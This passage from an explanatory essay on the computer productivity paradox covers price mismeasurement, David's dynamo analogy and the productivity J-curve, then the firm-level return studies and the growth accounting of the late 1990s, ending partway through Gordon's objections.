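Statisticians corrected some of these problems just as productivity growth was picking up. GAO's *Consumer Price Index* (2000), a report by the auditing agency of the US Congress, counted seven changes in how the consumer price index was calculated between December 1996 and June 1999. Corrections like these can make growth appear to speed up if statisticians do not fully apply them to earlier years. Gordon (1999), in *Has the "New Economy" Rendered the Productivity Slowdown Obsolete?*, named better price deflators as one of three causes of the measured rebound after 1995. About two decades after the Boskin Commission, the former official Brent Moulton put the bias remaining in the index at 0.85 points a year, according to the Sun Journal.

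A bigger change in definitions followed in October 1999, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count business software as investment. Until then, it had treated most software as an expense, like electricity. GDP includes only final products, so if a car company spent $1 million on a program, the program was excluded as a cost of making cars, while a $1 million robot counted as investment. The new rule also covered programs that firms wrote for themselves, and the bureau revised earlier decades to match.

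The effect on growth depends on how fast software spending rises. If software is 1.5% of output and grows 15% a year, while everything else grows 3%, then including it in output raises growth by about 0.015 × (15 − 3) = 0.18 percentage points. US growth figures for the 1990s rose by roughly this much, a tenth or two of a point a year. Total factor productivity growth rose by less, because software now counted as capital as well as output. The accounts still treated spending on training and reorganisation as an ordinary expense.

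### The same argument after 2004

When productivity growth slowed again after 2004, the mismeasurement argument returned. The World Economic Forum (2015) reported that Google's chief economist Hal Varian and several Silicon Valley entrepreneurs thought the official figures undervalued recent innovations. For example, a search engine can save a worker a trip to the library, but because it is free to use, its value does not appear directly in the productivity statistics.

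David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested this argument in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They found that official price indexes missed some of the improvement in IT hardware. But the error had distorted national productivity figures more between 1995 and 2004, when the United States made more of the hardware, so correcting it made the slowdown in labour productivity larger. They accepted that people benefited greatly from free online services, but mostly in their own time, outside the market production that productivity statistics cover.

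In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson calculated that the slowdown had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year in output by 2015. Existing estimates of the internet's unmeasured benefits were far smaller. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much IT a country produced or used.

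## Did the gains have to wait for time and complementary investment?

Another possibility was that computers were useful but needed more time to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David made this case in his 1989 essay and in a shorter version in the American Economic Review in 1990. He compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. David argued that in 1900 Americans could see dynamos everywhere but in the economic statistics, and that factories needed about another 20 years to get much out of them.

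### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a nineteenth-century factory usually powered its machines from a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts down to rows of machines. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

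The first central power stations opened in 1881, and a factory probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883. Many early users replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them turned the existing shafts for 1,200 looms. This was reasonable because the shafts already worked and only the power source had to change. In a big factory, a large steam engine was also cheaper to run than a motor, unless the factory could get cheap electricity from a river some distance away.

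In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, partly because a workshop could stop its shafts when it had no work. But fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. This usually cost more to install than group drive. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. But managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft. Overhead cranes could move through space that belts had blocked. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, workers could control the speed of each machine more closely, and a firm could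 add a new department without stopping the old ones. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker said that output often rose 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He was summarising the estimates of manufacturers who were early adopters, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

Unit drive spread slowly because much else had to change. Few owners would scrap a working factory, so unit drive arrived mostly with new buildings. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products. Power companies also had to grow, and in 1909 factories still generated the electricity for most of their motors. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer was recommending group drive for many uses.

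David (2000) restated the comparison and answered his critics in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. The figures below for 1889 and 1904 are David's, and the others are Devine's.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

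These shares probably exaggerate the later progress a little because they measure horsepower. A factory that switched from group to unit drive bought motors with several times the total horsepower, without electrifying any more machines.

Productivity growth came at a different time. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply after the First World War. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, a version of the paper for a conference that July, total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown less than 1% a year for more than 25 years, but grew about 6% a year from 1919 to 1929.

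Devine's data show that the gains of the 1920s came from more than capital deepening. Output per hour rose 72% between 1919 and 1929, and output per unit of capital rose 52% after halving over the previous 40 years. If factories had merely given each worker more equipment, output per unit of capital would normally have kept falling.

David also compared industries and found a strong association between the spread of unit drive and the productivity surge of the 1920s. This is better evidence than timing alone, but it can't separate the effect of the motors from that of other changes in the same years, such as the mechanisation of materials handling, which electrification also made easier.

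### How close was the match with computers?

David placed computers on the same path using Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimates of computers' share of the services of all business equipment. This measure leaves out buildings and land, so it is higher than computers' share of all capital. It rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. When Solow and Roach complained in 1987, American business had got about as far with computers as factories had with electricity in the first years of the twentieth century, roughly two decades before the productivity gains from electricity.

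David reported an even closer match in growth rates, but it depends on his extrapolation and, even more, on his choice of "secondary" motors, the ones that drove tools on the factory floor. The share of these motors grew 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and the computer share grew 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimates of the computer share ended in 1992, and David extrapolated the rest. Up to 1992 the computer share grew about 31% a year. The horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* imply that the share of all electric motors grew only about 15% a year from 1899 to 1914. David himself warned that such statistical matches are usually just coincidences.

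David's argument about when to expect the payoff is sturdier, because it rests on arithmetic. If converting to unit drive cuts a factory's inputs by 20%, we can calculate the saving for manufacturing as a whole from the shares in the table. Between 1889 and 1899 the converted share rises about tenfold, but only 4.5% of factories convert, so total inputs fall by 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9%. Between 1909 and 1919 the share only doubles, but 28% of factories convert, so inputs fall by 0.2 × 28 = 5.6%. David showed that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on total factor productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark of adoption. The effect is small in the early years, even though the technology is then spreading fastest in percentage terms.

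He concluded from the dynamo's history only that it might have been too soon in 1990 to be disappointed in computers, and he did not use it to predict whether or when productivity would surge.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists turned David's history into a more general theory. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Steam engines, electricity and computers are the usual examples.

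The theory explains why useful technologies can spread slowly. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign a lathe for an electric motor while few factories had motors, and factories gained little from motors while they had the old lathes. Each side's investment makes the other's more valuable, but neither gets paid for that benefit. Both therefore tend to invest later and less than they would if they could coordinate. Computers and software depend on each other in the same way.

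In later models, the transition itself can also slow growth. If a company moves 5% of its staff from serving customers to designing new procedures, it serves fewer customers until the procedures work. Across many companies, that can hold down productivity and wages for years. Some of the effort also goes into ideas that fail. David saw a parallel to group drive in the offices of the 1980s, which bought personal computers but often used them as terminals for the old mainframe, so they paid for both systems and reorganised very little.

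A drawback of the theory is that people usually recognise a general-purpose technology after it has succeeded. Anyone who classed the computer with electricity in 1987 was assuming that large gains would come, which was the point in dispute.

### The productivity J-curve

Such a transition can look worse in the statistics than it is, even if every price deflator is correct. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this error, which comes from complementary investment, the spending on training, reorganisation, software and new processes that a technology needs before it produces gains.

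Suppose a retailer pays 50 employees to spend a year working out a new way to run its warehouses. Statisticians treat this work as an ordinary expense, as they once did with most software, so they count the new routine as neither output nor capital. Measured productivity falls in the first year because the statistics include the employees' hours but not the routine they developed. In later years the routine helps the retailer make more deliveries. Statisticians count those deliveries but leave the routine out of the capital used to make them, so the extra output appears as higher total factor productivity.

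The size of the error follows from the growth-accounting equation. With true growth subtracted from measured growth, it is approximately:

error in total factor productivity growth = s_U × (growth of uncounted capital) − s_I × (growth of uncounted investment)

Here s_U is the yearly value of the uncounted capital's services, divided by measured output, and s_I is uncounted investment divided by measured output. At the start there is little uncounted capital and investment is rising fast, so the error is negative. Once investment slows and the capital is in use, the error turns positive.

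In this invented example, a company uses the same $1,000,000 of labour and ordinary capital every year. It spends four years reorganising. Each $100 of reorganisation permanently adds $20 a year to what the company can produce, starting the following year. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Year | Uncounted investment | Services of uncounted capital | Measured output | Measured productivity | Error in growth |
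|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95 | −5.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 910 | 91 | −4.2% |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 930 | 93 | +2.2% |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | +7.5% |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 1,060 | 106 | +6.0% |
| 7 | 0 | 60 | 1,060 | 106 | 0% |
| 8 | 0 | 60 | 1,060 | 106 | 0% |

A share multiplied by a growth rate equals a change divided by output, so the last column is easy to check. In year 3, the services of uncounted capital rise by 10 and uncounted investment rises by 50, so the error is (10 − 50) ÷ 950 = −4.2%. In year 5, services rise by 20 and investment falls by 50, so the error is (20 + 50) ÷ 930 = +7.5%.

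In this example, the company makes an ordinary $300,000 investment with a 20% return, and its true total factor productivity never changes. But its measured productivity falls 9% by year 3, recovers by year 5 and ends 6% too high, in a J-shaped curve. It would be wrong to conclude from the year 3 figure that the investment had lowered productivity, or from the year 6 figure that it had raised it.

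For the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the intangible investments tied to computer hardware and software would make the level of total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. The adjusted level is higher because the uncounted investment still outweighed the later overstatement, more than 60 years after the first commercial computers. One explanation is that businesses kept starting new rounds of investment before the old ones had fully paid off.

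This correction is large, but too small to explain the slowdown after 1973. Official total factor productivity growth fell by 1.7 percentage points a year, so by 1995 the level would have had to rise by about 45% to reach its earlier trend. Even if the whole 15.9% had built up by then, it would have closed little more than a third of the gap. The estimate is also uncertain, because companies do not keep accounts of what they spend on reorganisation and economists have to infer it.

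### Cheap computers and old computers

Triplett did not think electricity was a good guide to computers. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, and the price of electricity had never fallen nearly as fast. He argued that this made the two technologies spread in opposite ways. Water and steam power remained cheap enough to survive for decades, so electricity first made new things possible, such as building a factory away from a river. Computers were so cheap that they first replaced older ways of doing the same work, such as mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters.

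If Triplett was right, the most valuable uses of computers had come early. As a graduate student, he had carried his punch cards to the computer center and waited for the machine. By 1998 the computer on his desk sat idle until he needed it, because computing had become cheap enough for tasks of little value. Further price falls would add tasks worth even less, so there would be no reason to expect a delayed surge in productivity.

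David replied that Triplett had exaggerated the difference in price declines. He cited an estimate by Daniel Sichel that the real price of computer services, including software, fell 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. The real price of electricity fell only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but 6.8% a year in the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. He also doubted that faster processors gave users much more useful power when new software used up so much of the added speed.

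Triplett had the better case on prices. A two-thousandfold fall over 45 years is more than 15% a year, faster than electricity prices fell even in their best period, and David's comparison depends on counting software along with computers. But Triplett's conclusion about the best uses does not follow from the prices. Factories also started with the easiest use of electricity, replacing the steam engine, and the most valuable use came last because it required a different building. An insurance office can likewise buy cheap computers without reorganising its work.

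The dynamo analogy can also be made to fit a wide range of outcomes if nobody settles beforehand when the computer age began. David had stressed that factory electrification paid off about four decades after the first central power station. Triplett pointed out that commercial computers were already more than four decades old by 1998. Adding 40 years to the early 1950s gives the early 1990s, when American productivity growth was still slow. But in his price comparison David dated the new technology from the microprocessor and magnetic memory, around 1971, and 40 years from then would be 2011. Growth picked up in 1995, over 40 years after the first starting date and about 24 years after the second.

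### What could count against a lag?

In a 1997 paper titled *Waiting for Godot*, the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt complained that "the long run" was too vague to be useful. They thought the economy might face an extended transition in which the growing pains changed but never went away. Their complaint about vagueness is fair, because someone who believes in a lag can answer every year of poor figures by saying it is still too early, and could say the same about a technology that will never raise productivity.

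In 2000 David called himself a cautious optimist who thought very slow growth was unlikely to last, but he also wrote that nothing guaranteed a recovery. He did not claim to know when one would come, which kept him from misusing his own analogy. But the pickup after 1995 therefore supports his account less strongly than it would have if he had predicted it.

A testable version would need a time limit and an observable starting point. For example, it might predict that an industry's total factor productivity growth will rise within ten years of computers passing half of its equipment. The order of events across industries would then matter as well as the national average, as it did in David's work on the 1920s. The prediction would fail if industries that computerised early did no better than the rest after ten years.

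The J-curve can also be tested by its prediction that measured productivity recovers when complementary investment slows down. In the worked example, measured productivity jumps in years 5 and 6, as the company cuts its spending on reorganisation. If companies' spending on training and new processes levelled off and measured productivity stayed low for years afterwards, the more likely explanation would be that much of the money had been wasted. Waste was a serious possibility. Triplett cites a 1998 Wall Street Journal report that companies abandoned 42% of their IT projects before completion. An economist who counted the full cost of every abandoned project as valuable capital would find high true productivity even if computers had done nothing to raise it.

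Syverson (2026) reasons that the longer a recent acceleration in American productivity continues, the more plausible it is that AI is an important cause. By the same logic, a long run of slow growth should make promised gains less plausible, unless there is evidence that complementary investment is still under way.

None of these tests could have settled much in 1990, because they all required waiting. Comparing companies was quicker. If firms had to reorganise for computers to raise productivity, those that had already bought computers and reorganised should have been more productive than those that had only bought computers.

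## Did the companies that bought computers become more productive?

Economists compared companies using a production-function regression, which estimates how a firm's output depends on everything the firm uses. Brynjolfsson and his MIT colleague Lorin Hitt (1993), in *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems*, used this equation:

log(output) = a + b_C × log(computer capital) + b_K × log(other capital) + b_S × log(computer staff) + b_L × log(other labour and expenses) + error

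The regression finds the values of a and the b terms that best fit the data for all the firms. The term b_C is an elasticity, the percentage by which output is higher when a firm has 1% more computer capital and the same amount of everything else. For manufacturers, a could differ between industries and years, so the regression mainly compared firms in the same industry, such as one steelmaker with another.

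The yearly return on computers follows from the elasticity:

return = b_C × output ÷ computer capital

Among the manufacturers in the study, b_C was 0.0126 and computers were worth 2.18% of a year's output. A manufacturer with $1 billion of output would have $21.8 million of computers. Adding 1% more computers would cost $218,000 and would be associated with $126,000 more output a year. That is a gross return of 58%, before subtracting the computers' loss of value.

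Such a small elasticity is hard to measure, especially in the older data, where computers were mostly only about 1% of firms' expenses.

### The disappointing early studies

In a 1988 MIT working paper, the economist Gary Loveman ran a regression of this kind on 60 business units of 20 large firms, with data from the late 1970s and early 1980s. He estimated that IT's contribution to output was about zero, and Brynjolfsson reports that he found the same in almost every subsample. But the estimate was so imprecise that the 95% confidence interval for the return, as calculated by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, ran past 300% in both directions. Loveman's data were consistent with both very large losses and very large gains, so they were poor evidence that computers had no effect.

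Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt used figures for whole manufacturing industries from 1968 to 1986. They found that the last dollar spent on IT, which in their data included photocopiers and scientific instruments, produced only about 80 cents of value. Earlier purchases may have earned much more, so the result suggests that manufacturers had bought too much IT, not that all of it was a waste. Berndt and Morrison warned that measurement problems might explain their negative results.

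Paul Strassmann, a former computing executive, found no correlation between IT spending and return on investment in 38 service companies. Some of the best performers spent heavily on IT and some did not. Attewell describes an earlier Strassmann study of 40 large firms that also found no correlation between IT and productivity, though few details of it were published. Unlike a regression, a simple correlation does not hold a firm's other inputs constant. Profits are also a poor guide to productivity. If every insurer installs the same useful claims system and competition then forces premiums down, customers gain and profits return to their earlier level.

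### The paradox disappears from a sample

Brynjolfsson and Hitt had much better data. They used a yearly survey of computer managers at large American firms, run by the research company International Data Group, and matched the answers to the firms' published accounts. This gave them 1,121 yearly observations on 367 firms from 1987 to 1991. Together the firms produced about $1.8 trillion of output in 1991.

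The gross return on computers was 58% in manufacturing and 81% in manufacturing and services combined. The net returns were 44% and 67% if computers lasted seven years, and 25% and 48% if they lasted three. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that the paradox had disappeared by 1991, "at least in our sample of firms".

They had used essentially the same models as earlier researchers, so they credited the different result to newer and larger data. Computers may have paid off all along, with Loveman having too few firms to detect it. Or they may have started to pay off only after the painful corporate restructuring of the late 1980s, which would fit David's account of the dynamo. The results didn't show which explanation was right. Returns did not rise between 1987 and 1991, as they might have if restructuring had been gradually making computers more useful, but the mix of firms changed from year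 to year.

The sample also left out financial and telecommunications companies, because their output or their computers were too hard to measure. The study therefore did not test Roach's best example of wasted IT, which was finance.

Frank Lichtenberg of Columbia Business School confirmed the high returns with the same data and with a second survey. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000), a review of this research, reports estimates that generally exceed 60 cents of output a year per dollar of computers, compared with a yearly cost of about 42 cents. Oliner and Sichel's cost estimate of 68 cents for PCs in 1997 would have eliminated this gap, although PCs were only part of firms' computer capital.

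### Do well-run firms buy more computers?

Suppose a manufacturer makes 10% more than its rivals from the same inputs because it is well managed, and its managers like to buy computers. The regression would overstate the computers' contribution to output, because it would include some of the effect of good management.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1995), in *Information Technology as a Factor of Production*, dealt with this by giving each firm its own value of a. The regression then compares a firm with its own average over the years, so a lasting advantage in management no longer affects the estimate. They used data on more than 300 firms from 1988 to 1992 and combined computers with three years' spending on computer staff. The elasticity fell from 0.109 to 0.0495. About half of the apparent benefit had come from lasting differences between firms, but the rest was statistically significant and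 implied a gross return of about 53%.

This method can't remove differences that change over time. A company that has an unexpectedly good year might spend the extra money on computers, in which case higher output would have caused the purchases. If that were common, the estimated effect should be weaker in firms that were not growing and had no windfall to spend. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found an elasticity of 0.130 in those firms and 0.073 in growing ones, though the two were about equal once each firm had its own value of a.

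There is good evidence that more productive firms did buy more technology. Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske found in 1997 that factories with advanced manufacturing technology were more productive, but that they had commonly been so before installing it. The halved estimate is therefore more believable than the original one. It may even be too low, because comparing a firm with itself makes errors in the data matter more and removes any benefit from slow changes in organisation that made the computers more useful.

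### Larger returns over longer periods

Brynjolfsson and Hitt next asked whether total factor productivity grew faster at firms that added computers faster. They measured both changes over one year and over longer intervals. The figures below come from their draft *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000), which covered about 600 large firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers made up about 1% of these firms' costs, so an elasticity of 0.01 means that the computers produced about as much as they cost.

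| Interval | Elasticity of computers | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.010 | 0.004 | 3,936 |
| 2 years | 0.014 | 0.005 | 3,364 |
| 3 years | 0.001 | 0.007 | 2,775 |
| 4 years | 0.023 | 0.007 | 2,190 |
| 5 years | 0.024 | 0.008 | 1,606 |
| 6 years | 0.024 | 0.010 | 1,020 |
| 7 years | 0.028 | 0.015 | 488 |

Computers earned a normal return over one year, but over four years or more they produced more than twice what they cost. The published version of *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), which covers 527 firms, reports that computers' contribution to productivity was up to five times greater over five to seven years than over one.

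The estimates are less consistent than that summary suggests. The three-year estimate is close to zero, and the seven-year one is very uncertain. To guard against reverse causation, the draft also gives estimates based only on differences in computer purchases that could be predicted from outside factors, such as energy prices and the type of system a firm already had. With this method, the one-year estimate is higher, at about 0.02. The five-year estimate is no higher than that, and the seven-year estimate is 0.036. Brynjolfsson and Hitt admitted that these outside factors were far from ideal.

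Errors in the records could also make returns appear to rise over longer periods, because they blur a one-year change more than a seven-year change. But then the short-run estimates would be too low, and the high long-run returns would still need explaining. Innovative firms may also have been growing for other reasons and bought computers along the way. If so, spending on research and development should have shown the same rising pattern, and it did not.

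### The spending that nobody counted

If computers really earned several times their cost, firms were passing up easy profits by not buying more. Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought it more likely that the regressions had missed part of the cost. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on computers and $4 million on training and new procedures, and its output rises by $2 million a year. The return on the whole project is 40%, but a regression that counts only the computers gives 200%. The uncounted $4 million is the same kind of complementary investment that causes the productivity J-curve.

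If computers earned only a normal return in the long run, firms must have made about $6.50 of uncounted investment for each dollar of computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought this was far more than missing software and other technical items could explain. A study of large companies' share prices by Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang made a large hidden investment look more plausible. It found that a dollar of ordinary capital was associated with about a dollar of stock market value, while a dollar of IT was associated with $5 to $20. The extra $4 to $19 could be the value of new procedures and skills, but it could also partly reflect successful companies buying more computers.

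*Beyond Computation* describes what such investment involved at "MacroMed", a pseudonym for a large maker of medical products. The company bought flexible, computer-controlled machines to offer more variety. But its workers had learned to avoid stopping a machine to change products, and they ran the new machines much like the old ones. Managers eventually moved the equipment to a new site with young, handpicked employees. Productivity then improved so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors, who could buy similar machines, from seeing how to use them.

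For *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt surveyed about 400 large companies on how they organised work, and their main estimates cover 250 firms, according to *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*. Companies with more IT tended to have better-educated workers and to leave more decisions to individuals and teams. Firms in the top half for both IT and decentralisation were on average 5% more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

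This result is what we would expect if computers raise productivity only when companies also reorganise. It doesn't prove that, because managers who keep up with new ideas may both buy computers and reorganise, and also run their companies better in other ways.

### Did managers buy badly?

Roach had accused executives of "rolling the dice" on IT, and Brynjolfsson cites a 1991 review that found surprisingly little formal analysis behind major companies' IT purchases. If managers were generally buying too many computers, the last ones they bought should have returned less than they cost. Morrison and Berndt's estimated return of 80 cents on the dollar fits that prediction, but Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results contradict it, at least for large firms after 1987.

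Some firms clearly did make poor computer purchases. In a 1983 study of 138 medical supply wholesalers, William Cron and Marion Sobol found that heavy users of IT were mostly either very good or very bad performers. An average near zero, like Loveman's, can hide this kind of split. MacroMed would have looked mismanaged to a researcher who visited before the move to the new site.

The high measured returns on computers do not show that firms spent their money wisely. If reorganisation cost several times as much as the computers, the combined return may have been ordinary or even poor.

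### Did firms gain only at their rivals' expense?

Suppose two shop chains each sell $100 million of goods a year. One spends $1 million on a system for targeting advertisements and takes $5 million of sales from the other. A regression on the two firms would indicate that computers raise output, although the chains still sell $200 million between them and have spent an extra $1 million. High returns at individual firms therefore can't rule out redistribution. Morrison and Berndt found low returns for whole industries, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt later found high returns for firms. Redistribution would produce this combination, but so would unmeasured improvements in quality, because customers reward the better firm while the industry's price deflator doesn't capture the improvement.

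Individual systems often made a company more efficient and also took sales from its competitors. Baxter, a hospital supplier, let hospitals order electronically. Until then its sales staff had written out the orders by hand, at $25 to $35 each, and a large hospital could place 50,000 orders a year. The system cost about $30 million to set up and $3 million a year to run, and it saved $10 million to $15 million a year. Baxter's managers believed the company gained even more from additional sales to the hospitals that used the system, and it probably took some of those sales from competitors.

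In their 2000 draft, Brynjolfsson and Hitt argued that if firms were buying computers mainly to take business from each other, total corporate profits should have fallen, and they had not. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect profits. They also surveyed computer managers in 1997, who ranked winning new customers above cutting costs as a reason to invest. Brynjolfsson and Hitt took this as a sign that computers had improved products in ways the statistics missed, but it is equally consistent with firms taking customers from each other.

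Some benefits also went to competitors. When Walmart finds a better way to manage its supplies, for example, other firms copy it. Competitors' gains are largely missing from estimates of what a firm earns on its own computers, so the national benefit could be larger than the firm studies suggest. Brynjolfsson and Hitt acknowledged that their estimates could not show whether it was larger or smaller.

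### Positive results before the national recovery

Brynjolfsson and Hitt first reported high returns in March 1993, using data that ended in 1991. National productivity growth did not pick up until after 1995. In 1994, Attewell still wrote in a review that a growing body of research showed IT had not improved the productivity of the American economy or American firms.

The new results did little to rule out that view. They came from a few hundred very large companies, few or none of them in finance, and the first results did not separate the effect of computers from that of good management. Computers were also still a small share of costs, so even good returns at these companies implied little about national productivity.

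## What evidence ended the dispute?

Productivity growth began to pick up at the end of 1995, but economists were still sceptical of computers a year later. In the New York Times article *Measured in Productivity Gains, The Computer Is a Disappointment*, Uchitelle (1996) reported that computers had failed to bring back the strong growth of earlier decades. Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist, told him it was "a pipe dream" to think they would.

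Output per hour in American business outside farming grew 2.66% a year from 1996 to 1999, compared with 1.61% in the first half of the 1990s. That showed productivity growth had recovered, at least for the time being, but not that computers were the reason. Unemployment had also fallen to a 30-year low, and productivity often rises in a boom. Economists still needed to work out how much of the extra growth computers could account for.

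### Oliner and Sichel get a new answer

In 1994 Oliner and Sichel calculated that computers added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. In February 2000 they published new results from essentially the same method.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware's share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Growth of hardware, a year | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Contribution of hardware to output growth, points a year | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
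| Contribution of software | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Contribution of communications equipment | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Multiplying hardware's share by its growth rate gives a contribution of 0.014 × 17.5 = 0.24 points for the early 1990s and 0.018 × 36 = 0.65 points for the late 1990s. The late-1990s figure is close to the 0.62 that Oliner and Sichel got by calculating each year separately. If hardware had kept growing at 17.5%, its larger share would have raised the contribution only to about 0.32, so most of the increase came from firms adding computers faster.

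The method had changed a little since 1994. Oliner and Sichel now included communications equipment and the software firms wrote for themselves, and measured computers by what they could produce instead of by their market value. But the updated method still gives a small contribution from hardware for the years before 1996, so the answer changed because businesses had far more computers, not because of the new method.

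They then divided up the increase in labour productivity growth between the two halves of the decade, which was 1.05 percentage points:

- Growth in IT per hour of work contributed 0.46 points.
- Faster total factor productivity growth in making computers and the chips inside them contributed 0.26 points.
- Total factor productivity growth in making other chips contributed 0.11 points, and in the rest of business 0.32 points.
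- Other capital added 0.04 points, and slower improvement in the skills of the workforce subtracted 0.13.

The first two items add up to 0.72 points, or about two-thirds of the total.

Oliner and Sichel had to infer the figure for computer production from prices. If chip prices fall steeply every year while chipmakers' labour and material costs stay stable, chipmakers must be making more chips from the same inputs, or they would go out of business. On this reasoning, total factor productivity in chipmaking grew 45% a year in the late 1990s. Chips were worth about 0.9% of business output, so they added 0.009 × 45 = 0.41 percentage points a year to productivity growth. About 60% of chips went into computers, and these accounted for 0.25 points. Computer manufacturing added another 0.22, for a total of 0.47, which was 0.26 points higher than in the early 1990s.

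Chip prices fell mostly because production became cheaper, not because chipmakers accepted lower profits, as they might have, particularly during the Asian financial crisis. The profit margin of Intel, the largest chipmaker, rose from an average of 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99. A later paper, *Information Technology and Productivity* (Oliner and Sichel, 2002), cited an estimate that the prices of Intel's processors fell 24.5% a quarter from 1993 to 1999, or 21% after adjusting for changes in its margins.

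The 0.46 points from using IT are less certain, because growth accounting still assumed that computers earned the same net return as other capital. Michael Kiley, a colleague of Oliner and Sichel at the Federal Reserve, assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's work. He estimated that hardware had subtracted 0.27 points a year from growth between 1985 and 1998, and that its contribution would turn positive only when the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel replied that this exaggerated the losses from the transition, because computer systems need software, training and upkeep throughout their lives. Karl Whelan, another colleague, estimated a contribution of 0.82 points for 1996–98 by assuming that old computers stay fully productive until they are scrapped.

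### Jorgenson and Stiroh's results

A second growth-accounting study, Jorgenson and Stiroh's *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000), soon gave similar results. It used a broader measure of output that includes the services people get from their own homes, cars and appliances. Computer hardware contributed 0.46 percentage points a year to growth in 1995–98, up from less than 0.1 in 1959–73. Software and communications equipment added another 0.30.

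They attributed the investment boom to falling computer prices. Prices fell about 15% a year from 1990 to 1995 and 28% a year from 1995 to 1998, as chipmakers began releasing new generations of chips every two years instead of every three. Businesses responded by buying more computers and less of other things.

| Contribution to labour productivity growth, points a year | 1973–90 | 1990–95 | 1995–98 |
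|---|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.91 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Labour quality | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.44% | 1.37% | 2.37% |

Total factor productivity growth had nearly tripled from its 1973 to 1995 average of 0.34% a year. Many enthusiasts for the "new economy" believed that businesses using computers were gaining more efficiency than they had paid for. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence of such spillovers. Finance and other services had invested heavily in IT, but their productivity had grown slowly.

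However, Jorgenson and Stiroh's industry data ended in 1996 and covered hardly any of the years in question. The national figures were more compatible with spillovers from computers. Between the early and late 1990s, the contribution of IT producers to total factor productivity growth rose from 0.25 to 0.44 percentage points, while that of all other industries rose from 0.11 to 0.55. About 70% of the speed-up therefore came from outside IT production. Jorgenson and Stiroh said this might reflect spillovers from computers or unrelated progress, and that only newer industry data could show which.

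They also tested the effect of errors in the price indexes for software and communications equipment. If software prices had really fallen 16% a year and communications equipment prices 18%, IT production would account for all the total factor productivity growth of the late 1990s. But the contribution of other industries would still have risen by 0.40 percentage points, from −0.41 to −0.01. Better price indexes could therefore change the estimated level of productivity growth outside IT without removing its speed-up.

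### Gordon's objections

Robert Gordon, the most prominent remaining sceptic, accepted that productivity had grown faster. But he thought much of the increase was temporary and the rest came from a small part of the economy. He made this case in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (Gordon, 2000).

When business picks up, firms increase hours of work by less than output. Suppose a factory's orders rise 4% above their normal trend. By Gordon's estimate, the factory would eventually increase hours by about three-quarters as much, or 3%. Output per hour would then be about 1% higher, and higher still while hiring was catching up with orders, even though the factory had no new technology. The gain would disappear when orders returned to normal.

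Gordon estimated this relationship from data since 1954, then looked for the trend in output after 1995 that best fitted the hours people had actually worked. He took his estimates of computers' contributions from Oliner and Sichel.

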